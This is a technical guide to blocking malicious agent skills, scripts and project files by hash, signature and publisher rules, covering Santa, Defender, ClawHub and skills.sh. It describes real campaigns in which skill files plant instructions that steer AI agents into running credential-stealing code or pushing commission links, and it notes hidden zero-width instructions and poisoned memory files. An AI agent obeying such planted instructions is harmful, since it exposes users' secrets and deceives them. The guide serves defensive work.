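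When Santa allows a program, it saves the decision so it doesn't have to repeat the whole check at the next launch. This is especially useful with agents, which can launch the same program many times. Node, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a file of about 100 megabytes. Hashing it at one gigabyte a second takes a tenth of a second, so without saved decisions, a test run that launched Node 1,000 times would include 100 seconds of hashing. Santa has to discard a saved decision when the file changes, or the new contents would run without being checked.

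A CDHash rule identifies a program by its code directory, which is part of Apple's code signature. The signing tool divides the program into small sections called pages, computes a hash for each one, and lists these hashes in the code directory. The CDHash is a hash of that directory. Here are the two values that North Pole Security gives for one copy of Santa:

```
SHA-256: 66acf5c808ddb86c10137b5ae4c72cd14985ed2f90e5850d8e26ab962cb93c70
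CDHash:  ea7c2330699c760b2d6c2c3e703fde01ca54e9b4
```

The CDHash is shorter because Apple keeps only 160 bits of it, which is plenty to prevent accidental matches. That copy of Santa contains separate code for Apple and Intel processors. Each part has its own code directory, so a universal program like this has two CDHashes but only one SHA-256 hash for the whole file.

macOS checks a page against the code directory only when it loads that page into memory. If part of the file has changed but the program never uses that part, the program can still run with its original CDHash, even though its whole-file hash is now different. To make sure that using an altered page ends the program, Santa applies CDHash rules only to programs that run under Apple's Hardened Runtime, a stricter set of protections that developers choose when they sign their software.

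CDHash rules are therefore a poor choice for most malware, which may be unsigned or not use the Hardened Runtime. North Pole Security's *Execution rules* recommends Binary rules for blocking known malicious files and describes a CDHash rule as a way to pin one signed build. If a file has both kinds of rule, Santa applies the CDHash rule first.

Santa can also treat a program differently when an agent launches it. Since version 2026.9, customers of Workshop, North Pole Security's management server, have been able to label each run of Claude Code and everything that the run starts. Another rule can then block a program only when the label is present. Malware should be blocked no matter who launches it, but the labels could help with a remote administration tool that support staff need and their agents don't. Santa can't save decisions that depend on these labels, so it must evaluate the rule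 at every launch.

North Pole Security's *Known limitations* states that Santa checks only program launches. Any execution check covers only the ways of loading code that it monitors, so operators need other protections for the rest.

### Whole files and signed code

Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker* explains that AppLocker's hash rules use an Authenticode hash, named after the Windows system for signing software. The personal website mranv.pages.dev says that Windows Defender Application Control uses the same kind of hash, which leaves out a checksum, the signature, and the field that records where the signature is. Signing a program therefore changes the SHA-256 hash of the whole file but not the Authenticode hash.

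This can help when blocking malware. If analysts find a malicious program without a signature, then find the same program signed with a stolen certificate, they need two whole-file hashes to block both copies, but only one Authenticode hash. The disadvantage is that they can't copy the Authenticode hash from a threat report. They need the file itself so that Windows can compute the hash.

Some products have their own hashing methods. Carbon Black App Control, another product that restricts which programs can run, uses a "fuzzy" SHA-256 hash for Windows installer files in the MSI format, which leaves out the timestamps in the file. MSI files typically contain timestamps that vary from one machine to the next, so copies that do the same thing would otherwise have different hashes. VMware warns that an MSI file's SHA-256 hash is unlikely to work if it comes from any other source.

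| Hash | What it covers | Can an operator use a file hash from a threat report? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file SHA-256 | Every byte | Yes, in Santa's Binary rules and Defender's indicators |
| CDHash | The code directory of a signed Mac program | No |
| Authenticode hash | A Windows program without its signature and checksum | No |
| Carbon Black's SHA-256 hash for MSI files | The installer without its unique timestamps | Probably not |

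An Authenticode hash computed with SHA-256 has 64 hexadecimal digits, just like a whole-file SHA-256 hash, so checking the length won't reveal that someone has pasted one into the wrong product. Each entry in a hash list should record which method produced the value.

### Which files Defender checks

Microsoft's file indicators for Defender for Endpoint use whole-file hashes. On Windows, a block prevents the machine from reading or writing the listed file as well as running it, so Defender may stop a malicious program during the download, before an agent has tried to launch it. But the indicators work only for certain types of file, and Microsoft gives a different list for each operating system:

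- On Windows, they cover portable executable (PE) files, and only those ending in .exe or .dll.
- On macOS, they cover Mach-O files, which are compiled Mac programs, along with shell scripts and AppleScript files. AppleScript is Apple's language for automating other programs.
- On Linux, they cover ELF files, the standard format for compiled programs, and shell scripts ending in .sh.

The next table applies these lists to files that might arrive with a malicious skill or package. "Yes" means an indicator can block the file on that system.

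| File | Windows | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| openclaw-agent.exe | Yes | No | No |
| A compiled Mac program | No | Yes | No |
| A compiled Linux program | No | No | Yes |
| setup.sh, a shell script | No | Yes | Yes |
| calculate.py, a Python script | No | No | No |
| postinstall.js, a JavaScript file | No | No | No |
| SKILL.md, an instruction file in Markdown | No | No | No |

Some of the gaps are harmless, since a Mac can't normally run a Windows program. The gaps in the bottom three rows matter more, because those files work on all three systems. Defender's other methods might still detect a malicious script, but an operator can't rely on listing its hash to block it.

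If an analyst adds the hash of a malicious SKILL.md to the blocklist for the company's Windows machines, the entry will look like one for a program, because a hash doesn't indicate the file's type. A report that counts active entries as protection would wrongly include this one.

The analyst can avoid this by checking the file's type before adding the entry. Microsoft's *File resource type* lists isPeFile among the fields that Defender's API returns for a file. If the value is false, a Windows block won't work. If Defender has no record of the file, its name is a good enough guide to its type.

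### Defender's hash-computation setting

File indicators work properly only if Defender computes hashes for the files it scans, which a setting controls on each operating system. On Windows, leaving the setting unconfigured has the same effect as turning it off, according to the description reproduced in Tenable's *Enable file hash computation feature*. Microsoft says the Mac and Linux settings are also off by default.

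Microsoft says that blocking is less accurate on Windows when file hash computation is off. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which sets security requirements for US military computers, requires it to be on. The agency's reason, given in Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable the file hash computation feature*, is that enforcing allow and block entries for file hashes depends on this setting. To check a machine, an inspector confirms that the registry value EnableFileHashComputation is 1 (STIG Viewer, 2026). An operator can run the same check across a whole organisation, and should treat a missing value as a failure.

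On Linux, Defender's antivirus engine also runs in passive mode by default. In real-time mode, the engine scans files as they change. An operator who installs Defender on a Linux server for agents and adds a list of hashes may therefore need to change two more settings before relying on the list.

Computing the hashes takes time, for example when copying large files from a network drive, especially over a VPN, according to Microsoft. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes recommended settings, also recommends turning the feature on. But in guidance reproduced by Tenable, it warns of slower performance for people who often create new executable files, such as software developers. Programming agents do this too, since they may rebuild a program after every change. It makes sense to time a typical build with the setting on and off. If the difference is too large, the operator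 may need a different way to block programs on those machines, because turning the setting off would weaken every hash entry.

### Interpreters and scripts

An interpreter is a program that reads code from a file and runs it. Python runs Python scripts, Node runs JavaScript, and a shell runs shell scripts. Interpreters are legitimate programs that many people need, but they run harmful scripts just as they run useful ones.

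For example, an agent might use the math-calculator skill described earlier by running `python3 calculate.py`. The kernel loads Python, so the launch check compares Python's hash with the blocklist, and that hash is the same whatever the script does. Python then reads calculate.py as data, including the line that connects to the attacker's server. Listing the hash of calculate.py doesn't help unless something checks that file too.

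Blocking the interpreter would stop the script, along with every other script that uses the same copy of Python. It might also stop the agent. Gemini CLI, for example, runs on Node, so it can't run on a machine that blocks Node.

Santa ignores scripts because North Pole Security decided that managing them wasn't worth the administrative work and that blocking the temporary scripts many applications create could cause problems. Defender covers a few kinds of script on macOS and Linux. Veto can find and hash scripts that begin with a shebang, a first line that tells the kernel which interpreter to use. This works when a user or agent runs the script directly, because the kernel then opens the script file.

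Linux 6.14 added a more general solution, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. An interpreter opens a script and calls the kernel with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag. The kernel reports whether it would allow the file to run, without running it. Security software that takes part in this check could refuse a listed script before the interpreter runs any of it.

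Two settings determine what the interpreter should do with the answer. The first restricts it to files that pass the check. The second makes it refuse code that a user types or supplies as a piece of text, unless the code comes from a file that passes. The Linux kernel documentation explains what each combination is for:

| Only run files that pass | Refuse code that isn't in a file | Suggested use |
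|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The default, which trusts everyone; interpreters can still request checks so that administrators can record the results |
| On | Off | Ordinary user sessions, to protect trusted people from running a malicious script |
| Off | On | Services whose scripts another system already verifies |
| On | On | System services that should run only trusted scripts |

The second row suits a programming agent best. These agents constantly write and run short pieces of code to inspect a file or test an idea, so refusing all code that isn't in an approved file would stop much of their normal work. The second row could still disrupt this work if the kernel accepted only scripts on an allowlist, because the agent's new scripts wouldn't be on it. A blocklist would let new scripts run and stop only exact copies of known malicious ones.

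The kernel can check a script only if the interpreter's developers have added the call. The documentation recommends adding it to interpreters whose scripts can access a computer's files, as Python's can. It makes an exception for JavaScript in a web browser, because the browser should already isolate that code from the rest of the machine.

Another approach is to check the agent's action before it reaches the shell. Ona has a separate list of forbidden command patterns for its own agent. Microsoft's *AI agent runtime protection overview* describes a Defender feature that works with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI through hooks, which let other software inspect an agent's actions. Microsoft designed the feature to detect malicious instructions in the content an agent reads. A check at this stage can examine the whole command, including the script's name, whereas a launch check examines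 the program file. But the earlier check covers only the actions the agent submits. If a script later starts another program, the kernel's launch check still applies.

Instruction files raise the same problem as scripts. When Claude Code opens a malicious SKILL.md, the only program involved is Claude Code, which is legitimate and already running. The kernel treats the file as ordinary text, and no launch check takes place until the agent follows an instruction to run something.

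## Blocking skills and instruction files

An instruction file's hash can be checked at the registry, by the program that installs the skill, or by the agent program when it opens the file. The operator also has to decide what to hash, because a skill is a folder whose files can change separately.

### What to hash

An operator who wants to block the math-calculator skill, whose harmful line is in calculate.py, has four options:

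- Hash SKILL.md alone. Every skill must have this file, so it's easy to find, but here its text is harmless.
- Hash each file and list the harmful ones. Here that means calculate.py.
- Hash a manifest, which is a list of every file's path and hash in a fixed order. One value then covers the whole folder.
- Hash the bundle, the single archive (usually a ZIP file) that holds the whole skill.

The manifest for this skill would have two lines:

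```
[SHA-256 hash of SKILL.md]      SKILL.md
[SHA-256 hash of calculate.py]  calculate.py
```

If either file changes, its line changes, and so does the hash of the manifest.

A bundle hash also depends on how the files were packed. ZIP archives store a modification time for each file, and two compression programs can turn the same contents into different bytes. Embedded Artistry's *Creating Deterministic Zip Files with Git Commit Timestamps* (2025) describes programming course downloads whose hashes changed every time the files were repacked, so the company's upload step kept replacing archives whose contents hadn't changed. GitHub promised in *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023) to keep its source archives identical byte for byte, but committed to a minimum of only one year. A manifest avoids this problem. The tool in pkg.go.dev's *Samepack* (2026)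 records one for a release, then checks later ZIP or TAR archives against it, regardless of how they were compressed.

The next table shows which hashes of math-calculator still match after various changes. It applies when the registry adds a file containing the publisher's account and the version number to the bundle, as ClawHub does, and the manifest covers only the author's own files.

| Change | SKILL.md | calculate.py | Manifest | Bundle |
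|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone saves SKILL.md with Windows line endings | No match | Match | No match | No match |
| New version number, in the registry's records only | Match | Match | Match | No match |
| New version number, also written in SKILL.md | No match | Match | No match | No match |
| Another account publishes the same files | Match | Match | Match | No match |
| The attacker edits calculate.py | Match | No match | No match | No match |

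The version number has two rows because authors can write it in the header of SKILL.md, as OpenClaw does in its sample skill.

The hash of calculate.py is the most useful blocklist entry because it stops matching only when the attacker edits that script. The bundle hash stops matching after any change to the bundle, so it is poor at recognising returning malware but works well as a pin, which should reject any change.

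Listing the hash of SKILL.md as well would catch the skill even if its script were edited. But attackers often copy their instructions from a legitimate skill, and the entry would then block that skill too. A manifest hash is better when each file is harmless alone. If a SKILL.md tells the agent to install an ordinary remote administration tool with the attacker's password, the operator can list the manifest hash to block that combination without blocking the tool itself.

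### Normalising text before hashing

Software can ignore line endings by converting them to one form before it computes the hash. This is called text normalisation. A Windows line ending is two bytes, 0D 0A in hexadecimal, and a Unix one is the single byte 0A. A 40-line SKILL.md therefore grows by 40 bytes when Git converts it for Windows. Converting it back before hashing gives both copies the same value. On Linux, this command does it by deleting every 0D byte:

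```
tr -d '\r' < SKILL.md | sha256sum
```

Normalising doesn't change a file that already has Unix line endings, so its normalised hash is the same as its ordinary SHA-256 hash. An operator can copy such a file's hash from a threat report and use it as either hash. If the researcher hashed a Windows copy, only the ordinary hash will match, so it makes sense to compute and look up both hashes for each text file. Programs and images should have only the ordinary hash, because a 0D byte in them may be meaningful data.

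Normalisation before hashing should generally go no further than line endings. Removing extra spaces, blank lines or invisible characters as well has little benefit, since an attacker who knows about it can change a word instead. Removing invisible characters is also dangerous. OWASP describes instructions that attackers hide in SKILL.md files with zero-width characters, which a person can't see but a language model can read. If the software stripped those characters before hashing, a harmless file and the same file with hidden instructions would have the same hash, and an allowlist that approved the first would also approve the second.

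### ClawHub and VirusTotal

In February 2026, after several companies had reported hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the registry began checking skills with VirusTotal. OpenClaw described the process when it announced the arrangement:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive with consistent compression and timestamps, so that packing the same input again gives the same bytes. It includes a file called _meta.json, which holds information about the publisher and the version history.
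2. ClawHub computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole archive.
3. It looks for the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal already has a Code Insight verdict on that archive, ClawHub gets the result immediately.
4. If there is no such verdict, ClawHub uploads the archive.
5. Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads the skill from SKILL.md onwards, including any scripts it refers to. It reports what the skill does, such as downloading and running code, accessing sensitive data or steering the agent into unsafe actions.
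6. ClawHub approves a skill with a "benign" verdict. It adds a warning to a suspicious one, which people can still download, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
7. ClawHub scans every active skill again each day.

The hash is used only to look up an existing verdict, which saves an upload and a new analysis if someone has already submitted exactly the same archive. Step 5 produces the verdict itself. The daily scans can change that verdict even when the archive and its hash stay the same, for example because an antivirus company has since learned to recognise a program inside the archive.

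The hash of a malicious bundle on a blocklist won't match the installed skill. ClawHub's client unpacks the bundle into a folder and adds a file of its own, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*. To reproduce the bundle's hash, an operator would need to rebuild the bundle exactly, including the correct _meta.json. The operator can check the hashes of individual files without rebuilding it.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had left available between February and May 2026, while these checks were running. One of them, omnicogg, had a README.md that began with a malicious command, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. The padding doesn't prevent hashing, which takes about a fiftieth of a second for this file at one gigabyte a second. Unit 42 published a SHA-256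 hash for the skill, so anyone can now block that exact copy.

Another of the five, money-radar, downloaded a list of financial products from the publisher's website each time the agent used it, then instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill, so the skill's hash would stay the same and its verdict might too.

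ClawHub has since reduced VirusTotal's role. By September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed it alongside two scanners designed for skills, Nvidia's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, produces the final risk analysis and uses VirusTotal's results as one source of evidence. ClawHub also rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because the current version of A.I.G can't inspect them.

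### The same files under another account

A malicious skill republished from a new account should get a new bundle hash, because the archive includes the publisher's details. OpenClaw does not say so directly, but a user-written guide on ClawHub offers some support, since it says that _meta.json contains the publisher's internal user ID. Anyone with two accounts could check by publishing the same harmless skill from both and comparing the hashes in the VirusTotal reports that ClawHub links to. The result wouldn't necessarily apply to plugins, a separate kind of package, because OpenClaw's *HTTP API* says that ClawHub leaves its own metadata out of plugin downloads.

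The security company Bitdefender found that attackers often clone malicious skills and republish them under slightly different names, according to The Hacker News. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill called clawhub that disappeared from the registry on 3 February 2026. A variant named clawdhub1 was still available and had nearly 100 installations.

When the bundle hash is new, ClawHub's lookup finds nothing and VirusTotal analyses the skill again. The attacker gains only if the second analysis misses what the first one found. A company that blocks only the old bundle hash has no second analysis, so it should also block the hashes of the harmful files, which the new account doesn't change.

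Hash blocking works best when the harmful part is a separate file. Unit 42 describes an account that put the same payload into most of its skills. If the payload is a script, one blocklist entry can cover all of those skills. If it's a paragraph pasted into different SKILL.md files, each file has its own hash and needs its own entry.

ClawHub also computes a second SHA-256 value for each skill, which OpenClaw calls a fingerprint. The publishing command uses it to check whether the registry already has the same content, but an author can still publish that content again under a new version number. The fingerprint therefore can't depend on the version number in the registry's records, which makes it more like the manifest hash in the table. ClawHub's API can return the version that matches a fingerprint, but it also requires the skill's name, so an analyst can't use it to find the same files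 under other names. ClawHub itself could compare the fingerprints of new skills with those of every skill it has blocked, and refuse unchanged copies from any account.

### The skills.sh campaign

Attackers can also publish a harmless skill first and change it later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July and began gaining installations.

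On 11 July, the attacker added a file called setup-installation.md to seven skill folders. It listed a command as the first step in the supported way to install Paperclip. The command downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it with Node and deleted it. The program collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files, named SKILL.md, still described ordinary tasks, but they referred agents to setup-installation.md whenever Paperclip needed installing. Anyone who reviewed or hashed only the SKILL.md files would have missed the command.

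| Date | What happened | What hashes could do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The skills were exact copies of the real ones. | A blocklist entry would have blocked the real skills too. A pin could have recorded the clean files. |
| 11 July | The attacker added the malicious document. | A pin would have revealed the change. A blocklist had no entry to match. |
| 30 July | The attacker added another way to run the malware. | Earlier bundle hashes missed the new version of the main skill. |
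| 1–2 August | Zenity found the skills and reported them. Vercel and GitHub removed them. | Operators could block the listed files and search for installed copies. |

The malicious skills were available for three weeks before Zenity found them. Somebody reported the same attacker's two PyPI packages sooner, one in less than two hours and the other in less than one. The counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations across the Paperclip skills. That total can count the same person more than once, because the counters don't identify unique users and Zenity added them up across several related skills.

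All seven copies of setup-installation.md were identical on 11 July, so one file hash would have matched them all. Zenity had to publish seven archive hashes for six skills because each archive was different and it had collected two versions of the paperclip skill. It also published two more hashes for later versions of the setup document.

Removing the skills from skills.sh and GitHub left copies on users' machines, and according to Zenity also possibly in other repositories. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gives Zenity's warning that people who had installed the skills needed to delete them by hand. An operator can find unchanged copies by hashing text files. On Linux, this command searches a home folder for Markdown files whose hashes are in a file called bad-hashes.txt:

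```
find ~ -type f -name '*.md' -exec sha256sum {} + | grep -F -f bad-hashes.txt
```

A search for the hash finds copies that someone has moved or renamed, as long as the name still ends in .md. It misses copies with converted line endings, so a thorough search would also compare hashes computed after normalising the line endings. Even if the search finds nothing, the attacker's program may have run and deleted itself, so the team also needs to search network records for connections to the attacker's server.

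### Checks at publication, installation and loading

A check at publication can protect everyone who uses the registry. A check at installation uses the latest blocklist and works for skills from any source, provided people use the installer. A check at loading happens each time the agent program opens a file, so it also covers changes on the machine. The table shows which of them can stop an exact copy of a malicious file:

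| Situation | Publication | Installation | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is on the list before anyone publishes the skill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its hash reaches the list after publication but before installation | No, unless the registry rescans | Yes | Yes |
| Its hash reaches the list after installation | No | No | Yes |
| Someone replaces a clean file with a listed one after installation | No | No | Yes |
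| The file arrives inside a code project | No | No | Yes |

ClawHub runs the VirusTotal scan separately from publishing, and OpenClaw says in its API documentation that people can download a plugin while its scan is pending. Someone who installs a plugin within minutes of its publication may therefore get it before the scan returns a verdict.

Checking files when the agent program loads them gives the most complete coverage, and hashing a 10-kilobyte SKILL.md takes only about ten microseconds at one gigabyte a second. Many agent programs give the model the description of every installed skill at the start of a session, so checking a skill only when the agent chooses it is too late to block a malicious description. The agent may also open other documents later with its ordinary file-reading tool, as it would have with setup-installation.md. The program needs to check those files too, either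 by hashing the whole folder in advance or by hashing each file as the agent reads it.

The program must also give the model the same bytes it hashed, just as a kernel check must hash the file it runs. OWASP warns that OpenClaw watches skill folders and loads changes without a restart, so an attacker who can write to the folder can alter SKILL.md during a session. A check that runs only at startup would miss this change. OWASP recommends turning off automatic reloading outside development.

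Some hash lookup tools can't check a skill folder. The VirusTotal option in ClawScan's command-line version looks up one local file at a time and returns "skipped" for a folder, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. A script that treats "skipped" as "clean" would approve every skill folder.

### Hashes missing from skill clients

Skill registries often compute a hash for every file at publication, but many never send these hashes to the installer, so it cannot check downloads against them. The installer may then record only a skill's name and version, and when it reinstalls the skill, it accepts whatever the registry delivers under that name.

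When ClawHub's client downloads a plugin package, it verifies the SHA-256 hash. For skills, OpenClaw's documentation describes the client downloading a ZIP archive, extracting it and writing two small record files, but no hash check. Even when hashes are available, software may not check them. OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing the hashes for the archive or its files. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.8.

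The client computes a fingerprint of an installed skill before updating it. If the fingerprint matches no published version, the client refuses to overwrite the folder unless the user insists. This protects the user's own edits and can also reveal that someone else has changed the files, but it doesn't stop the agent from using them. ClawHub's "pin" command is also weaker than a hash pin. It prevents the client from replacing the skill, but OpenClaw doesn't describe it as checking that the files stay the same.

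Software package managers have already solved most of this with lockfiles. The npm and Rust package managers record a hash for each package they install, and Go does the same in a file called go.sum. A skill lockfile could do it for each file:

```
math-calculator 1.0.0
  SKILL.md      [SHA-256 hash]
  calculate.py  [SHA-256 hash]
```

A colleague who installed from this lockfile would get the same two files or an error. This matters most for skills that come straight from a Git repository, where the "version" is often whatever the main branch contains at the time. Hashes also help when an owner merges one skill into another on ClawHub, because the old name then leads to the second skill. The hashes would reveal that the files were different, whereas someone using a lockfile with only names would get the second skill without warning.

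Lockfiles would also help during incidents. When Zenity published its hash for setup-installation.md, a company with per-file lockfiles could have searched them to find which projects had installed the file, without scanning every machine. A lockfile shows what someone installed rather than what is there now, so it can't replace checking files when they load. OWASP suggests keeping a central inventory of skills as well, with each one's version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan result.

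### AGENTS.md and other project files

An AGENTS.md file usually arrives when someone copies a code project with Git, so no registry has scanned it and no skill installer has run. Skills can arrive this way too. One of the seven copies of setup-installation.md was in .claude/skills/design-guide, inside the attacker's copy of Paperclip. Claude Code looks for a project's skills in the .claude/skills folder, so a developer could have picked up the skill by opening the project, without visiting skills.sh.

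A skill inside a project can also replace one that the user installed. OWASP explains that OpenClaw gives skills in the current workspace priority over installed ones, and installed ones priority over those that come with the program. If a company has pinned a safe skill called deploy and a project contains a malicious skill with the same name, the agent uses the malicious one, even though the pinned copy still has the right hash. The hash check therefore has to cover the file that the agent loads.

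Some project files can cause harm before the agent reads any instructions. Claude Code's settings file can contain hooks, which run commands automatically. OWASP describes flaws in earlier versions that let a malicious project run code and steal API keys as soon as someone opened it, before any warning appeared. The developers had fixed these flaws by January 2026. OWASP advises treating configuration files like these as executable code, and the same caution makes sense for AGENTS.md. A hash check should therefore run after Git copies the project but before the agent starts in it.

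Git can help with line endings here. When it converts a text file for Windows, it normally still stores the version with Unix endings. This command hashes the stored version of AGENTS.md, so it gives the same result on Windows, Linux and macOS:

```
git cat-file blob HEAD:AGENTS.md | sha256sum
```

A check that reads the last committed version of a file from Git may miss later edits to the copy on disk. The agent reads the copy on disk, so that needs checking as well. Git's own identifier for the file can't replace its SHA-256 hash, because Git normally uses SHA-1 and adds a short header before hashing.

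A blocklist will rarely match an AGENTS.md file. Most projects write their own and keep changing it, so few malicious copies will be identical unless an attacker reuses one across many projects. It is more practical to pin the file: a team can approve the current version and have the agent program prompt for a review whenever the hash changes. A team that edits the file twice a week would have about 100 reviews a year, most of which can be part of its existing code review.

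Agents' memory files are harder to check by hash. OWASP warns that malicious skills can write instructions into MEMORY.md or SOUL.md, which OpenClaw reads in later sessions, and that deleting the skill doesn't remove them. These files differ on every machine, so there's no common hash to block. They also change during normal use, so pinning their hashes would cause constant alarms. After removing a malicious skill, someone has to read these files or restore copies made before the skill was installed.

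## Combining file hashes with publisher trust

A hash entry covers one known file. A publisher rule allows or blocks everything from one source, including files nobody has seen yet, so it can replace hundreds of hash entries. But it treats that source's good and bad files alike. Most operators therefore need both kinds of rule, and must know which takes effect when they conflict.

### What a code signature proves

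The most reliable way to identify a publisher is by a code signature, which shows who signed a file and that the signed bytes haven't changed since. Suppose a company called Acme signs its backup program:

1. Acme creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. A certificate authority, a company that checks identities, issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to Acme.
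3. Acme's signing tool hashes the program and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
4. A user's computer hashes the program again and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. The computer checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

If an attacker changes the signed part of the program, step 4 fails. The attacker can sign the altered copy with another key, but then the certificate won't name Acme.

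None of these steps examines what the program does. Acme could sign malware on purpose, or unknowingly after an attacker had changed the source code of one of its programs, and the signature would be valid either way. Signed skills have the same limitation. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that a signature doesn't prove a skill is safe, only that it is the one somebody signed. NVIDIA's *Agent skill trust pipeline* therefore uses a scan to judge whether a skill is safe to run, and a signature to show that it is the version reviewers saw. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, likewise concludes that signed records of how software was produced certify something narrow that doesn't include safety.

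### Account names and signers

On ClawHub, a publisher is an account with a handle such as @alice. OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains that before the server creates a release, it checks whether the signed-in user may publish under that handle. Anyone who gets the skill later has to trust ClawHub's record of that check.

| | Registry account | Cryptographic signer |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the publisher | A handle | A public key, usually with a certificate |
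| Who can check it | The registry, at publication | Anyone with the files, the signature and a trusted certificate |
| If someone copies the files to another site | The copy has no reliable link to the account | The signature still works |
| What an impostor needs | Access to the account | The private key, or access to a system that signs with it |

A skill can also move to another account, and a rule for the old account then no longer covers it. OpenClaw lets someone with administrator access to both accounts make the transfer. ClawHub does prevent one simple deception, because authors can't label their own skills with topics such as "verified", "official" or "trusted-publisher", which OpenClaw reserves.

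For packages, ClawHub offers trusted publishing, which ties releases to one GitHub repository and one automated workflow in it. OpenClaw says this removes the need to store a long-lived ClawHub token in the repository, where an attacker might steal it. The evidence of a release's origin goes to ClawHub, so a user's computer can't check it independently.

### Skill signing in 2026

In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* listed a signing protocol for skills as future work. Working tools now exist, but they cover few skills. NVIDIA signs the skills in its own catalogue and calls this a public experiment in its announcement. Each skill folder contains a signature file, skill.oms.sig, which covers every other file in the folder. A user can check the signature with a program such as model-signing, which needs the skill folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's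 root certificate.

The example command in the announcement includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which accepts files that the signature doesn't cover. An attacker could then add a document with malicious instructions to the folder, and the check would still pass. NVIDIA's documentation recommends strict checking, without this option, for production releases.

The documentation also tells users to download the certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace both, so an organisation should keep a certificate it has already checked instead of downloading a new one with each skill.

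haiku.skills' *Signing and verification* describes another working tool. It uses Sigstore, a service that lets people sign with an email address or a GitHub workflow instead of managing their own keys. The operator chooses which identities to trust. This choice matters because a valid signature from a stranger is worth very little. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes a similar check for agent cards, which are files that describe agents: the software confirms that the signer is the expected repository and workflow, and that a public log records the signing. In haiku.skills, signing is optional and unsigned skills load normally.

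Researchers have proposed stricter designs. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent program loads a skill only if its signer is on an approved list and the signature is valid. The program locks that list before it reads anything from outside, and no new skill can load until the program restarts. That would stop an agent from loading a malicious skill from a project it opened mid-session. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes turning each skill into a signed credential that names its author and having the agent's system check the credential at installation. Until such designs are in common use, a publisher rule for a ClawHub skill will usually have to rely on the account name.

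### The account with more than 300 malicious skills

Even a rule based on an account name can save a lot of work. By early February 2026, VirusTotal had analysed 3,016 OpenClaw skills. About a tenth of them, 314, were malicious skills from the ClawHub account hightower6eu, and the account's total was still growing.

Blocking those skills by bundle hash would take at least 314 entries, and each new skill or version would need another. One rule blocking everything from hightower6eu would cover them all, along with anything the account published later, without anyone having to find or analyse it first.

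The registry is the best place for this rule because it can protect every user at once. For example, OpenClaw banned the accounts behind the five skills that Unit 42 reported. A company can also block an account in its own installation process. The URL of a skill's public ClawHub page includes the publisher's handle, so whoever approves an installation can see it.

The rule does not cover malicious skills from other publishers. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* counts at least 1,184 malicious skills that have appeared on ClawHub, with hightower6eu as the largest contributor. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one of the account's malicious skills posed as a tool called "Google Workspace". Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* lists a malicious skill with nearly the same name from a different account, devbd1.

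People can also get malicious skills from outside the registry. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that a GitHub repository continued to serve malicious skills after OpenSourceMalware's team had raised the matter with OpenClaw several times. A rule in ClawHub's installer wouldn't apply to a skill copied from that repository, but a check for the hashes of the skill's harmful files could still detect them.

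### Where publisher rules fail

An attacker whose account is blocked can open a new one. This doesn't work against an allowlist of publishers, because the new account isn't on it. To get past an allowlist, the attacker has to take over an approved publisher or get approved as a new one.

An attacker with a stolen signing key can sign malware as an approved publisher. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate to mark it as untrusted, but security products respond differently. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes an option to treat files with revoked certificates as unsigned. Santa doesn't check for revocation or expiry, according to North Pole Security, so an operator has to block the certificate explicitly.

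Compromised maintainers are harder to defend against because the attacker doesn't need to steal the signing key. If someone adds malware to Acme's source code, Acme's build system will sign it with the same certificate as every other release. Trusted publishing has the same weakness, since an attacker who controls the approved repository can publish through the approved workflow.

Honest publishers also release dangerous software by mistake. Old versions of BGInfo, a Microsoft tool that shows a computer's details on its desktop, had a security flaw. *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition* (paulberg, 2025) advises blocking those versions and says the latest one has a fix. Blocking everything from Microsoft would make no sense here.

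| Problem | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| An account publishes only malware | Block the account |
| An attacker steals a signing key | Block the certificate, then allow the publisher's replacement |
| One release contains malware | Block the harmful files by hash |
| Old versions have a security flaw | Block those versions by publisher, name and version number |

Mistakes in publisher rules affect far more software than mistakes in hash entries. NHIMG's *Microsoft Defender false positives and code signing certificate trust* describes how Defender wrongly flagged legitimate certificates from DigiCert, a large certificate authority. Publisher rules also need maintenance because certificates expire. Microsoft's *Windows support for the Application Control for Business new CA handling logic* (2025) explains that the company's own 15-year issuing certificates began expiring in July 2025 and that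 it changed how Windows handles rules that refer to them.

### Conflicting rules in Santa

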